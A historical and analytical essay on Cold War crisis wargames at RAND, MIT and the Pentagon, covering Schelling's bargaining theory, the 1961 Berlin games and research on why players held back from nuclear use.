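# Cold War political-military crisis games: RAND, Thomas Schelling and Proud Prophet

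## How RAND built two Cold War games, one on fixed rules and one on judgement

In a political-military game, or crisis game, teams act as governments in an invented crisis and choose diplomatic and military moves. Researchers at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, began running such games in the mid-1950s, and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and the Pentagon later adopted them. They wanted to learn how governments might manage a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union, and how it might lead to nuclear war.

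The Blue team plays the United States, often with its allies, and the Red team plays the Soviet Union. Control is the group of umpires, who write the opening scenario, pass messages, rule on outcomes and often play all the other countries. A move is one round, in which each team decides what to do and Control reports the results. In free play, teams are not limited to a fixed list of actions, and Control judges what each action leads to. All the games involve deterrence and escalation. Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Escalation is an increase in the violence or geographical scope of a conflict. The most feared step is crossing the nuclear threshold by using the first nuclear weapon.

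RAND grew out of a collaboration between the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company shortly after the Second World War, as Dayé (2020) recounts in *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*. Its analysts had to think about the atomic bomb, which had made most military experience look useless. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, reportedly told his wife after reading about Hiroshima that everything he had written was obsolete. The bomb had been used twice, both times against a country that had none, and nobody had seen a war, or even much of a crisis, between two governments that could both use it. Olaf Helmer, a RAND mathematician, described war gaming as a substitute for the experiments that no one could run.

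### The mathematicians' game

Helmer, Alexander Mood and J. O'Connell guided the work on RAND's first "Cold War Game", which the mathematics division built in 1954. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructed it from RAND's archive. Mood wanted to test war plans scientifically, which required fixed rules so that players could replay a situation with one thing changed. Helmer hoped to predict the real-world effects of a prescribed American strategy by having one player follow it while the others imitated the reactions of other countries. Political experts could help set up the model and supply its data, but he wanted no intuition from them during play. He compared the human player to an analogue computer that receives stimuli and returns decisions.

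Another RAND mathematician, Robert Specht, saw that a realistic game soon becomes too complicated to repeat, while one simple enough to repeat is hard to believe. This problem remained after both of RAND's games had ended. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) contrasted the complaint that nobody can replicate free-form games with the complaint that rigid games leave no room for moves their designers did not foresee.

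The designers first thought of giving each player a country, but settled on having each player represent a centre of power, so that the players jointly managed nineteen countries. Each country had a rudimentary economy of five commodities, which players could develop and trade. Players also negotiated alliances and acquired control of countries, and they could use underground organisations to sabotage a rival's military effort, start strikes or try to overthrow a government. The military rules covered foreign bases, peacetime deployments, and conventional and atomic war. A full game took two weeks.

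Everyone played with open boards, so players could see as much of each other's boards as the layout of the room allowed. The staff of RAND's systems research laboratory, where the games took place, complained that this turned the exercise into "just a game". They had a point, because much of the danger in a real crisis comes from not knowing what the other side has or intends, and open boards removed a good part of that uncertainty.

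The rules for nuclear war fitted into a small table. It gave the share of a country's capital, population and military strength that an H-bomb attack destroyed:

| Level | When it applied | Capital | Population | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year, or the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | Otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | All cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

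Emery found no further discussion of these attacks in the records, so it is unclear what made an attack Level 3. The other rows are clearer. If a country that nobody has yet bombed attacks one with 100 units each of capital, population and military strength, the target drops to 50 units of capital, 70 of population and 70 of military strength. A quarter of its "effective population" must then spend the next year in emergency service. If that phrase means the survivors, 17.5 of the 70 units leave ordinary work and 52.5 remain to run an economy with half its capital.

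If a second bomb fell on the same country in the same year, the instruction was to "use maximum", which most naturally means taking the larger of the two losses in each column and ignoring the smaller. On that reading, a second Level 1 attack left the capital loss at 50% and did no further damage. Had the losses compounded, the country would have fallen to 25 units of capital, 49 of population and 49 of military strength. Only a Level 3 attack could do more damage, destroying another ten units of capital and ten of population. Ten bombs of the same level therefore did no more damage in a year than one, and even the worst year left 60% of the people alive. A player could hardly use such a table to think about escalation, because bombs after the first added little or no damage.

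A second oddity of the rules is that they gave a player who expected a nuclear war good reason to start it. If Blue bombs Red first, Red loses 50% of its capital and 30% of its population and forces. If Red retaliates in the same year, its attack counts as Level 2 because Red has already been hit, and Blue loses only 30% of its capital and 15% of its population and forces.

Minutes from May 1954 record a round in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged hydrogen bombs early on, after which a third player, a "synthetic Middle East", occupied them both. The final round began in the present, covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out. RAND's social scientists criticised the political model as unrealistic. Helmer replied that he had neither sought nor claimed realism, at least in detail, and that threats, bribes, subversion and aggression had gone on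 throughout. But he had also wanted to predict the consequences of American strategy, and it is hard to see how a game could do that without being realistic about what those consequences depend on.

### The social scientists' game

Hans Speier, a German exile who headed RAND's social science division, and his colleague Herbert Goldhamer led the design of a rival game, which they also called the Cold War Game. Bessner (2013), in *The Night Watchman*, a study of Speier's career, describes it as a reaction to the dominance of game theory at RAND. Game theory is the mathematics of competition and cooperation, and does not require human players. Speier thought it useful, but nonsense on its own, because RAND's mathematicians ignored the history and institutions within which governments make decisions. German and Japanese officers had played political games in the 1930s and 1940s, but Speier and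 Goldhamer did not know this when they designed theirs.

They played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two plays lasted a few days each and served mainly to work out the procedure. The third took four weeks in the summer of 1955, with a dozen RAND staff giving it about half their time. For the fourth, in April 1956, three senior Foreign Service officers joined the RAND specialists, and all thirteen team members worked on it nearly full time. A Western European team played alongside the opposing Blue and Red teams, and consultants on economics and physics, including Herman Kahn, were on call. The players were specialists who, according to Goldhamer and Speier (1959) in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, had all lived for a time in the country whose government they represented and knew many members of its ruling groups.

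To propose a move, a team sent a written, dated document to Control, RAND's term for the referees, and specified who should and should not learn of the move. Control then judged whether a real government could make that move, given its legal limits, past decisions and weapons. After debating the move with the player, Control could reject or amend it. Control could also override the team's instructions on secrecy by leaking part of a move to the other side or passing on false information. Players had to give their reasons in writing, and a player who wanted to pass might have to explain why. Control could also return the game to an earlier move and play a different sequence, which is about as close as free play comes to a controlled experiment.

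Another group played "Nature" and introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines, riots, inventions and the deaths of important people. Goldhamer thought that without these the game would reduce reality to events that governments chose to start.

The instructions to the teams were deliberately unequal. Red and the Europeans had to do what they judged their governments would really do, while Blue could try any strategy it thought best, regardless of the current administration's policy or domestic opinion. The exercise therefore tested American strategies against the expected behaviour of everyone else. This limited how surprising Red could be, since its moves had to match what the experts thought Moscow would do.

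In the episode that RAND's Joseph Goldsen reported most fully, Red kept modernising its forces while pursuing a "peaceful" foreign policy and avoiding sensational aggression. The NATO governments then began to doubt the whole concept for a war in Europe and refused heavy military budgets until someone persuaded them that the weapons and tactics made sense. The French team, with its unstable cabinets, exasperated Blue. The episode closely resembles the views of Speier, one of the referees in the fourth play, who had advised the Eisenhower administration in June 1955 that Soviet leaders talked of easing tensions in order to gain an advantage. When a game's outcome matches its organisers' opinions, one cannot tell from the play alone whether they were right or had merely built those opinions into the game.

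In 1959 the game's designers, Goldhamer and Speier, listed three benefits. The game educated its players, who learned how the parts of the political world were connected and felt the pressures under which officials decide. It let people try out a strategy "prior to the test made by history itself". It also raised questions for research. The quarrels inside NATO, for instance, led the players to work out the conditions on which the United States might offer its allies a share in nuclear weapons and the allies might accept.

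Education has the strongest support of the three. Bessner traces the design to Karl Mannheim, Speier's teacher in Germany, who wanted students to learn politics by taking part in a simulation of it. The claim about strategy is harder to pin down, because Goldhamer wrote in his 1954 design paper that he was not trying to build a game for testing cold-war strategies quickly and effectively. The two statements make most sense together if a "test" meant finding objections to a plan rather than scoring plans against each other. Goldhamer and Speier did not list forecasting among the benefits, and their method could not produce the probability of a war. Bloomfield (1959), an MIT political scientist who had learned the technique from RAND, called the notion that games could predict the future "the ultimate temerity" in his lecture *Political Gaming*. One of his reasons was that nothing guaranteed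 that Americans playing foreigners would react as foreigners do.

### Why one game went nuclear and the other did not

Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game. Emery regards the pair as a strong test of how a game's design shapes decisions, and attributes the difference to realism. Emery argues that the social scientists' players felt the weight of their decisions, which engaged moral intuitions that restrained them, whereas the mathematicians' players saw deaths as fixed percentages and didn't feel that weight. Nobody in either game seems to have argued in moral terms, so Emery has to infer the players' moral intuitions from how they acted.

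The best evidence for this comes from W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist who summarised the experiments in 1958. He wrote that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print and criticised Western leaders as timid were just as cautious once they had to decide, and they judged real decisions differently afterwards. This is good evidence that the game sobered people, but much weaker evidence that conscience was the reason. Davison attributed the caution to the awful consequences that might follow an ill-advised move. A good share of those consequences would have fallen on the player's own country, and deterrence is supposed to work through that kind of fear.

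Emery concedes that self-interest is at least as plausible a reason for restraint as ethics. The reply is that self-interest should have restrained the mathematicians' players too, and since it did not, something else must separate the two games. This step does not go through. What self-interest recommends depends on what a player stands to lose, and the two games set very different stakes. In one, a table capped the damage and halved the human cost of retaliation for whoever struck first. In the other there was no cap, and Control could rule that almost anything followed from a bomb. The same selfish player could sensibly attack in the first setting and hold back in the second. (The table comes from a document of 1955, so it may not have governed the exchange that the minutes of May 1954 describe. The fate of those two players, whom the Middle East promptly occupied, also suggests that bombing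 was not always clever play.)

The instructions differed as well. A Red team told to do what Moscow would do will not open with hydrogen bombs unless its members think Moscow would, and in 1955 few specialists can have thought so. Some of the restraint therefore came from the instructions rather than from emotion. The starting point mattered too. The social scientists' rules had play begin from the world as it stood, and later plays began in the near future, while Red chose a quiet policy that gave nobody a reason to shoot. Bloomfield warned that a political game could be over in five minutes if the organisers picked a problem in which one side had no real alternative to committing its strategic forces. His own game about a coup in Poland did not end in hostilities, so a dangerous subject is not enough to cause them. Still, the social scientists' four plays included no comparable emergency,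 so they are weak evidence of how the same people would have behaved in one.

Diplomats and area specialists filled one game, while the other had only one political scientist among its players. Drawing on three decades of running such exercises at RAND, Jones (1985) argued in *On Free-Form Gaming* that outcomes cannot be compared mechanically when the players change. Keeping the same players does not solve the problem, because they learn from one game to the next. Several of the social scientists took part in more than one play, so the four results were not independent.

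Four plays is also a very small sample, and two of them were short trials of the procedure. Even if each play had a one-in-three chance of nuclear use, all four would pass without it about one time in five, since (2/3)⁴ is roughly 0.2.

Emery may still be right about emotion. RAND could have tested this by putting the same people through both sets of rules, or by running the social scientists' game twice and reporting the dead only as percentages in one run, but nobody there seems to have tried either. The contrast between the two games is decent evidence that design can help decide whether players use nuclear weapons, but poor evidence about which part of the design matters. Before treating restraint in a crisis game as a fact about governments, a researcher has to rule out the game's rules as the cause. A larger set of games came later, including the 26 that the political scientist Reid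 Pauly studied.

RAND did not run the game for long. Bessner reports that RAND's analysts concluded it took too much time from their other work. The State Department officials who had played in 1956 thought it was useful for training, and RAND's social scientists took the method to universities and war colleges. It then spread from MIT to the Pentagon, where Thomas Schelling, an economist with his own theory of bargaining, was soon writing crisis games for senior officials.

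## Schelling's crisis games and the theory of bargaining behind them

At MIT, Lincoln Bloomfield made RAND's technique much shorter. His first exercise, in 1958, took three days at Endicott House in Dedham, Massachusetts. It had ten teams because he expected its Polish crisis to reach the United Nations and wanted players for Africa, Asia and Latin America. For the second, in September 1960, he worked with Harvard's Center for International Affairs and cut the number of teams to two. Thomas Schelling's Berlin games used much the same format.

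### A crisis game from start to finish

The 1960 game concerned a revolt against a corrupt pro-Western government in a poor country, which Schelling later remembered as Iran. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes how it ran. A graduate student spent five weeks on background papers, including a ten-page account of the world on 14 September 1961, exactly a year ahead. The players read these in advance but learned the crisis details only on the first morning. In the scenario, the rebel leader had asked the American ambassador for support without success, Moscow had backed the rebels at once, and fighting had begun.

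Each team had seven members, including a chairman, a military adviser and a record keeper. The teams did not meet during play. By three o'clock on the first day, each had written down its aims, its reading of the situation and its first move. Control, with two umpires and five consultants, then worked out the combined result of the two moves, added events in other countries and gave each team a new situation. The teams made four moves in three days. On the fourth morning, everyone met to compare what each side had intended with what the other had understood.

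Bloomfield used the military advisers because political games had long tended to stop when shooting started. If the teams went to war, the advisers from Red, Blue and Control could meet, quickly estimate how the fighting would stand after a day or three days, and return the game to the players.

The organisers wanted to study a military confrontation, but both teams kept avoiding one. The umpires therefore moved the game forward thirty days overnight and told both sides that their positions would collapse unless they at least considered sending forces. The game ended in hostilities. One umpire thought the intervention had only hastened a clash that was coming anyway, but nobody could know that without playing the missing month. The fighting is therefore poor evidence that such a revolt would draw in the superpowers.

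### What Schelling changed

At a Harvard seminar in 1988, Schelling explained what he had wanted from the games (transcript in Gould, 2003, *Living in the Question?*). RAND had an elaborate facility for gaming limited war, but its designers fixed the limits beforehand, including which weapons the players could use. In the Korean War, as he saw it, the two sides had discovered the limits while fighting. He wanted a game that left everything open, so that any restraint would come from the players. They would make mostly military decisions, but for diplomatic reasons.

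Schelling also wanted no role-playing. Players were to take responsibility for their own decisions rather than imagine what somebody else would say. A team was five to eight equals, with a chairman who helped them agree. Bloomfield's Red team in 1960 still had instructions to behave as the Kremlin probably would, so the move away from role-playing seems to date from the Berlin games of 1961. The prospectus for those games told both teams to find the best strategy consistent with their side's objectives, and explained that the game explored what each side could do, "not what they would do". This made for better bargaining, since Red was really trying to outthink Blue, but it left much less basis for claiming that the games showed how Moscow would behave.

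The prospectus credited the format to Bloomfield, Schelling and Max Millikan, who directed MIT's Center for International Studies, though Schelling's account makes it sound like his own invention.

### Bargaining by action

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated most conflicts as bargaining. Two enemies want different things, but both want to avoid a ruinous war, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For Schelling, winning meant doing well by one's own values, which may not require the enemy to do badly. He compared war to a strike, since a successful strike doesn't bankrupt the employer and may never take place.

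Governments can bargain through actions, such as occupying territory or leaving it, as well as through words. Schelling called this tacit bargaining. It works only if both sides can recognise the same place to stop. He called such places focal points, which people choose because each expects the others to choose them. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without communicating beforehand. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In a war, a river or a border can be a focal point. So can a complete ban on nuclear weapons, because "none" is much easier to recognise than "only a few small ones". The critical essay *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* objected that his subjects shared a culture, which is a serious problem if the aim is to understand Americans and Soviets. Crisis games with Americans on both teams have the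 same problem.

Commitment means deliberately giving up some freedom to back down. One of Schelling's examples was the "trip wire", a small force placed in the enemy's path. He recalled that the Western garrisons in Berlin had about 7,000 American and 5,000 or 6,000 British and French troops, far too few to hold the city. But Soviet leaders knew that an American president could hardly ignore their deaths. A government can also try to leave the next dangerous decision to its opponent. In GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986*, Schelling described sending troops down the Autobahn to Berlin with orders to keep moving, clear obstacles and fire if fired upon. The Soviets would have to let them through or start a fight.

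A threat of all-out war over Berlin was hard to believe because carrying it out would have been disastrous for the United States too. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a country takes a step that might lead to war even if nobody decides to start one. In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain it as a way of scaling down a threat that is too large. The threatener controls the probability of disaster but gives up control in advance over whether it happens.

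The numbers in this example are invented. Blue sends a convoy to Berlin, and Red must let it pass or resist. Red loses 10 in public humiliation if it concedes, Blue loses 20 if its access to the city is cut off, and each side loses 1,000 if there is a war. If Red resists, war breaks out with probability *p*. If war doesn't break out, Blue wins its access, and Red avoids the humiliation because it never gave way.

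- Red prefers to concede if 1,000*p* is greater than 10, so the chance of war must exceed 1%.
- Blue prefers to run the risk if 1,000*p* is less than 20, so the chance must stay below 2%.

At a 1.5% chance of war, a confrontation carries an expected loss of 15 for each side. Red would lose less by conceding, but Blue would lose more by giving up the city, so Blue can credibly send the convoy and Red should let it pass. If resistance made war certain, Blue would lose 1,000 to avoid losing 20, and Red would not believe the threat.

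The range depends on who gets what if the risk is run and war does not come. Suppose Red suffers its loss of 10 even without war. Its expected loss from resisting is then 10 + 990*p*, which is worse than conceding however small the risk, so the range has no lower limit. Suppose instead that Blue loses the city even without war. Its expected loss from running the risk is then 20 + 980*p*, which is always more than its loss from giving up, so Blue will carry out the threat only if it has already made stopping impossible.

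In a real crisis nobody knows *p*. If it were 5%, Blue's expected loss would be 50, and Blue would have done better to give up Berlin. The risk also accumulates. A government that ran a 1.5% chance of war ten times would face about a 14% chance overall.

### Whether the games tested the theory

Game theorists calculate what players with consistent aims should do, given what the others may do, whereas the organisers of crisis games put people in separate rooms and record what they decide. Schelling thought that the assumption of rational behaviour was productive, but that its results might be either a good approximation of reality or "a caricature". The organisers did not think their games could show which. The Berlin prospectus ruled out testing policies or predicting outcomes, because the game had too many arbitrary elements and one play could not prove much. Bloomfield thought pure game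 theory only partly relevant to political games and possibly misleading.

The games mostly illustrated Schelling's ideas and gave officials practice in applying them, but they were not the source of the main ones. He had put *The Strategy of Conflict* together from essays, and it came out in the same year as the Iranian game. By his own account, his thinking about Korea led him to gaming.

The games did correct some of Schelling's expectations. He had thought it would be easy to bring players to the brink of nuclear war, but it was not. He also found that teams greatly overestimated how well the other side would read their signals. A team would carefully design a move to make a certain impression, and the opponents would miss much of it, even though both teams were American. This is a difficulty for the theory of tacit bargaining, because people from the same government ought to find it easiest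 to read each other's signals. It does not refute the theory, since a subtle signal is not a focal point, but it suggests that governments should rely on very obvious signals.

Other lessons from the games were more practical. Schelling told GBH that the speed of a response often mattered more than its size. A platoon might be enough if it arrived within a day, but a later response needed a larger force. Another game tested a plan under which the Americans, British, French and Germans had agreed in advance what to do at each of three stages of a crisis. The agreement did little to limit the players' freedom to disagree. Instead of arguing about what to do next, they argued about which stage they were in, on exactly the same grounds as before.

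### The Berlin games of September 1961

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been pressing the Western powers to leave since 1958. Schelling dated the idea of a Berlin game to a dinner in Washington on 4 July 1961, where Walt Rostow, a White House adviser who had been at the Iranian game, discussed it with Charles Hitch, a Pentagon economist. Schelling spent the summer at RAND building the game with another economist, Allen Ferguson. They first wanted to study the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, and asked its officers whether they might launch only half the planes on a doubtful warning. But the players became so absorbed in Europe that they never came close to using the bombers.

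East Germany began closing the border on 13 August. Nine days later Nitze (1961), in *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, invited officials to play. Paul Nitze headed the Pentagon's international security office, which was paying RAND for the game. He feared that misinterpretation inside or outside the government would be very damaging, and gave the event the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning". His proposed players included Rostow, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and Bundy's deputy Carl Kaysen. The list does not show who came. Schelling remembered Kaysen playing, but said most participants were at about the level of deputy assistant secretary.

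The game was meant to give officials practice in conveying intentions through military action and reading the enemy's intentions. Red and Blue were to have four members each. In each session, they would write down what they would do at once, what they expected the other side to do and how they would respond. Control could then run the two plans forward together by hours or days. After four sessions, the teams would exchange all their papers. Red, Blue and Control would then separately judge the likely outcome before a final joint discussion.

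The opening situation had to put both teams in an emergency. In Schelling's Berlin games, it was usually an uprising in East Germany, with Soviet troops moving in and the Western garrisons caught in the middle.

Two sessions took place that month, and later accounts have treated them as one. Nitze planned the first for Friday 8 to Monday 11 September and was still discussing with the White House whether he could use Camp David, the presidential retreat. According to the archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game* (1961), the game of 8–11 September had four moves and about four players a side, and a separate memorandum covers a game at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October. Schelling recalled Camp David as the first game, but he also remembered people playing there from five o'clock on Friday until five on Sunday, which fits the dates of the second session. The Camp David game was therefore the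 later one, unless the first was also held there, which no document confirms.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, says that play ended near the status quo, with some conventional violence but no nuclear war, and that both sides thought they had won. She places the game at Camp David less than a month after the Wall went up, which fits the date of the first session and the place of the second, so it is unclear which ending she describes. The violence is also hard to reconcile with Ferguson's memory that Control could not get a fight started, though perhaps it came from the scenario or from Control. Both sides could have thought they had won if Blue mainly wanted to stay in Berlin and Red mainly wanted to avoid a war.

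Schneider also says that players took the lessons "straight to the Cuban Missile Crisis" of October 1962, when President Kennedy blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles. The blockade looks like a move from one of Schelling's games, because it left Soviet ships to decide whether to force a confrontation. Some influence is likely, given who was on Nitze's list. But Schelling said in 1988 that he had briefed nobody beyond the closing discussion, and could only suppose that players had passed the lessons on to their superiors. His ideas had also reached the White House separately from the games, in a paper on nuclear strategy in Berlin that Bundy sent Kennedy in July 1961, before either game took place.

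At first, Kennedy's advisers do not seem to have been applying a lesson they had learned the year before. Dixit and colleagues recount that the advisers seriously discussed only air strikes and invasion until 18 October, although Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had mentioned a blockade two days earlier. Support for a blockade grew when George Ball of the State Department compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and when the civilians learned how large an air strike the military wanted. Showing that the games changed a decision would require a document from the crisis that mentions them.

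### The Pentagon takes up the method

Nitze had kept a place on his list for a colonel from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's own war-gaming group. The Joint War Games Agency, which ran such exercises at the Pentagon, kept the separate teams and free play but used far more people. The Hoover Institution's record of SIGMA I-64, the agency's Vietnam game of April 1964, lists three teams of about fifteen players and only two moves. More agencies could take part, but two moves gave each team just one chance to respond to its opponent, which is very little for a method meant to study how two sides interpret each other.

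On Halloween 1963, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Attorney General Robert Kennedy were among the players in four simultaneous games about insurgency. Kennedy offered to ask his brother, the president, about a two-day exercise on managing a nuclear crisis, but the president was assassinated three weeks later. Schelling came to think that presidents should not play, because they would always be wondering how they looked to the people watching. After he stopped running games, the organisers tried putting senior and junior officials in separate tiers. By his account this never really worked, because the senior officials did not become seriously involved.

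### The argument at RAND in 1964

In 1964 Robert Levine, a RAND analyst, argued in a series of internal papers that crisis games were less useful than their supporters believed. Schelling and William Jones, a colleague of both men, replied. The exchange stayed inside RAND until Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991) reissued it as *Crisis games 27 years later*. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine thought the issues were still relevant.

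Levine worried that people who had played through a plausible crisis would start to think it probable, because it had become more real to them than the crises they had not played. Schelling's defence of games did not depend on the scenario being likely. He defined a game as having at least two groups making decisions, neither of which knows all of the other's plans, information or actions. This produces real misunderstandings, dares and attempts at intimidation, which one person or a team working together cannot produce. A game can therefore be useful even if its scenario is unlikely, but its players may still come to think the scenario probable. The Berlin prospectus had asked players not to take the course of events too seriously, yet Schelling said he had never seen people so engaged in an imaginary situation, and the involvement that makes a game instructive also makes it hard to discount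 afterwards.

Levine also objected to the "ersatz history" of the scenarios and the "ersatz people" who played foreign leaders. On the scenarios, Jones replied that organisers could start from current news and add future weapons, since quarrels such as the one over Cyprus tended to last. He could think of worse ways to plan, such as refighting the last war. Schelling gave his fullest answer on the players only in 1988, after the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann told Schelling he had just made the case against having Americans play Soviets. Schelling replied that one could still learn how a crisis would look to Soviet leaders if they thought like Americans, and see how poorly signals got through even when both sides thought alike. That is a good defence of using the games to study miscommunication, but not of using them to estimate how much risk Moscow would accept.

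Levine's third objection was that if a game's result reads like a confirmed policy conclusion, somebody will probably treat it as one. Schelling pointed to a use for games that did not require the result to be evidence of anything. Someone who hides a face in a picture already knows where it is, so they have to show the picture to somebody else to learn how hard the face is to find. A planner who has designed a signal likewise needs somebody else to show how hard it is to read. Levine still had a point about how people use results. In 1988, for example, Ferguson looked back and said that deterrence "did seem to work very well in the Berlin game".

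The best-known version of Schelling's defence of games is in his 1987 essay *The Role of War Games and Exercises*, though the hidden face already contains the idea and he may have used the wording earlier. He called it an impossibility theorem: however rigorous or imaginative people are, they cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to" them. He concluded that games could produce insights that analysis, reflection and discussion could not.

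Schelling's premise is true, but it shows only that a planner needs other people. A sharp colleague reading a draft might supply the missing idea without any game. A game adds opponents who do not know the plan and want to defeat it, which is a real advantage when the planner needs to learn how opponents will interpret it. But two teams of American officials may miss the same things. In 1961 Bloomfield planned to have another institution repeat his 1960 game, preferably alongside an ordinary round-table discussion of the same problem. Counting the ideas that came up only in the game would have tested Schelling's claim directly.

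## What made crises escalate or stop in play

RAND's analysts kept playing crisis games while they argued about them. Averch and Lavin's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964) described three exercises set in Europe a few years in the future, between 1966 and 1969. William Jones designed the procedures, and Robert Levine, who was criticising the method the same year, took part.

### Three crises in Europe

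In each exercise, Blue was at a local military disadvantage in a place it had publicly promised to defend. In the first two, Red seized territory or tried to change the legal status of Berlin. In the third, it exploited a quarrel between two smaller countries. In all the scenarios, either superpower could absorb a nuclear first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. Jones changed the format each time to correct the faults of the previous one.

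| Exercise | Playing time | Format | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Flank | Two afternoons | Teams of five planned separately, then revealed their plans to each other in a seminar | Too little time to agree on a plan, and each side knew the other's |
| Central Front | Five mornings | Both teams met at once and sent Control their plans for a set period ahead | Players thought it unrealistic to stick to a plan once events had moved on |
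| South Flank | Two weeks | Teams met on alternate mornings, and Blue had separate political and military sections | Blue's political section could not get military information quickly |

Blue's players disagreed about escalation more than about anything else. Some wanted small steps, each adding as little as possible to what Blue was already doing. They argued that these would test Red's intentions at a low level of violence, keep Blue's other options open and give Red more chances to back down. Others objected that Red could predict small steps and, with its local advantage, match them. They preferred large jumps, so that Red could not calculate what Blue might do next.

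The compromise was to start with low-level pressure and escalate sharply if that failed. In all three games, Red answered Blue's early moves in kind, so Blue decided that more low-level pressure was useless and moved to a much higher level of violence without testing Red's intentions again. Averch and Lavin thought this often meant too little pressure at first and too much later.

Matching Blue's moves was a simple rule for Red. Red had already changed the situation in its favour, so it needed only to block Blue's attempts to reverse the change. It did not have to predict Blue's behaviour, and it could tell the world that Blue was the aggressor. But matching increases the danger without changing who is ahead. If Blue sends a brigade and Red sends another, Blue is no closer to getting its territory back, and two more brigades are facing each other.

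Red could hope to persuade Blue to stop by matching its moves, which would show that Red cared about the outcome as much as Blue did. But Blue's players believed that a defeat in Europe would shift the whole balance of power, and they preferred a large escalation to accepting defeat. Red would usually have settled for a small political gain, and it was now running a risk of nuclear war far greater than that gain could justify.

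Because both sides could retaliate, Blue's jumps depended on convincing Red that Blue might act irrationally and use force far beyond what its interests justified. Daniel Ellsberg, another participant, had lectured in 1959 on Hitler's political uses of madness, but Blue found the technique hard to copy. Red could dismiss an apparently irrational move as a bluff, especially from a democracy. A larger and faster jump would be more convincing, but only because it brought Blue closer to a war it did not want. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" avoids part of this difficulty because no one has to seem willing to choose all-out war.

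### How much of the escalation came from the game

Some of the causes would have been present in a real European crisis. Blue refused to negotiate until Red had restored the original situation. It thought a ceasefire would let Red consolidate its gains, and even a complete withdrawal offered to induce talks would have made Blue look weak. The teams rarely offered each other a face-saving way out, and Averch and Lavin doubted that the game itself caused this. Governments seldom make such offers publicly when their prestige is at stake.

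The rules also contributed to escalation. Red and Blue could communicate only through formal notes and a "hot line", both of which Control screened. They had no ambassadors to talk privately and no go-betweens whose words they could disown. A diplomatic note sent without a military move tended to look like weakness, while a military move without a note could mean almost anything. The teams therefore combined the two, and could hardly send a serious message without also moving forces. A real government can delay while its diplomats find out what the other side wants, but in the games a team that waited often lost its best options.

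Control also played every ally and neutral country, and knew both sides' plans. It found only two reasonable ways to play an important third country, as silent or as wavering. In the South Flank game, Blue heard nothing from one such country, drew conclusions from the silence and took actions it might otherwise have avoided. Red heard that the same country was wavering and told Control that it was ready to accept Blue's terms for negotiation. Control then changed the country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. Because Control prolonged a crisis that had been about to end, the escalation that followed is weak evidence of whether such a crisis would escalate on its own. The umpires at MIT had intervened in a similar way in 1960.

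Averch and Lavin thought a real crisis would probably escalate more slowly, because governments would have more diplomatic options at each level of violence. They were less sure that it would stop at a lower level. They also noticed that Red matched Blue's moves more consistently than Soviet leaders had in the past. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Soviet leaders could have responded to American pressure by putting pressure on Berlin, but they did not. Red's players were Americans, and a mechanical rule like matching each move may have been the easiest for them to agree on.

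The similarity of the three games is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people played in all of them and each began with Blue weaker on the ground in a place it felt unable to give up. Averch and Lavin warned that crisis games predict poorly and are "doubtful sources, of themselves, of conclusions on crisis phenomena". They wanted to use the games to find hypotheses that other methods could test. Yet they told the Air Force that the games consistently showed how much political leaders would value the ability to reinforce a crisis area quickly. That is plausible, but Blue players who start with too few forces are very likely to ask for more.

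### Why players did not use nuclear weapons

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines what held players back in a larger set of games, using archival records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972 against opponents with and without nuclear weapons. Many of the players were senior officials, and the records include long discussions in which they explained their decisions afterwards. The government has released these discussions more readily than records of real nuclear deliberations, because the information it protects in game files is mainly technical, such as the capabilities of weapons. The sample includes only games whose records survived and became available, so it may not represent all the games that officials played.

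Pauly looked in the records for five reasons not to use nuclear weapons, and Ludvik (2019) reported the counts in *Article Review 120*. Players mentioned deterrence (here, the fear of retaliation) in twelve games. In nine games they said nuclear weapons would not be useful, and in eight they worried about their country's reputation. Ethical objections came up in only three games, and the danger of setting a precedent in one. A game could count toward more than one reason.

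Ludvik, a security scholar at Charles University in Prague, admired the data but objected, among other things, that restraint needs explaining only if the players had some reason to use nuclear weapons, and Pauly's appendix described most scenarios in only a few words. His example was POLEX I, which the appendix calls a "Poland crisis". It appears to be Lincoln Bloomfield's 1958 MIT exercise, which never reached open hostilities, so its players had no obvious occasion to use a nuclear weapon. Mandel (1977) reports in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* that POLEX I also had no government players, so it tells us very little about why officials hold back.

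Ludvik also found about a quarter of the coding debatable. In a 1972 game called EPSILON 72, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced, and they also worried about escalation. Pauly counted this as deterrence, though it seems to be evidence of both deterrence and doubts about the weapons' usefulness. Recoding a few games could change the order of the top three reasons, which are only four games apart, but it is much less likely to bring ethics, with three games, up to deterrence, with twelve.

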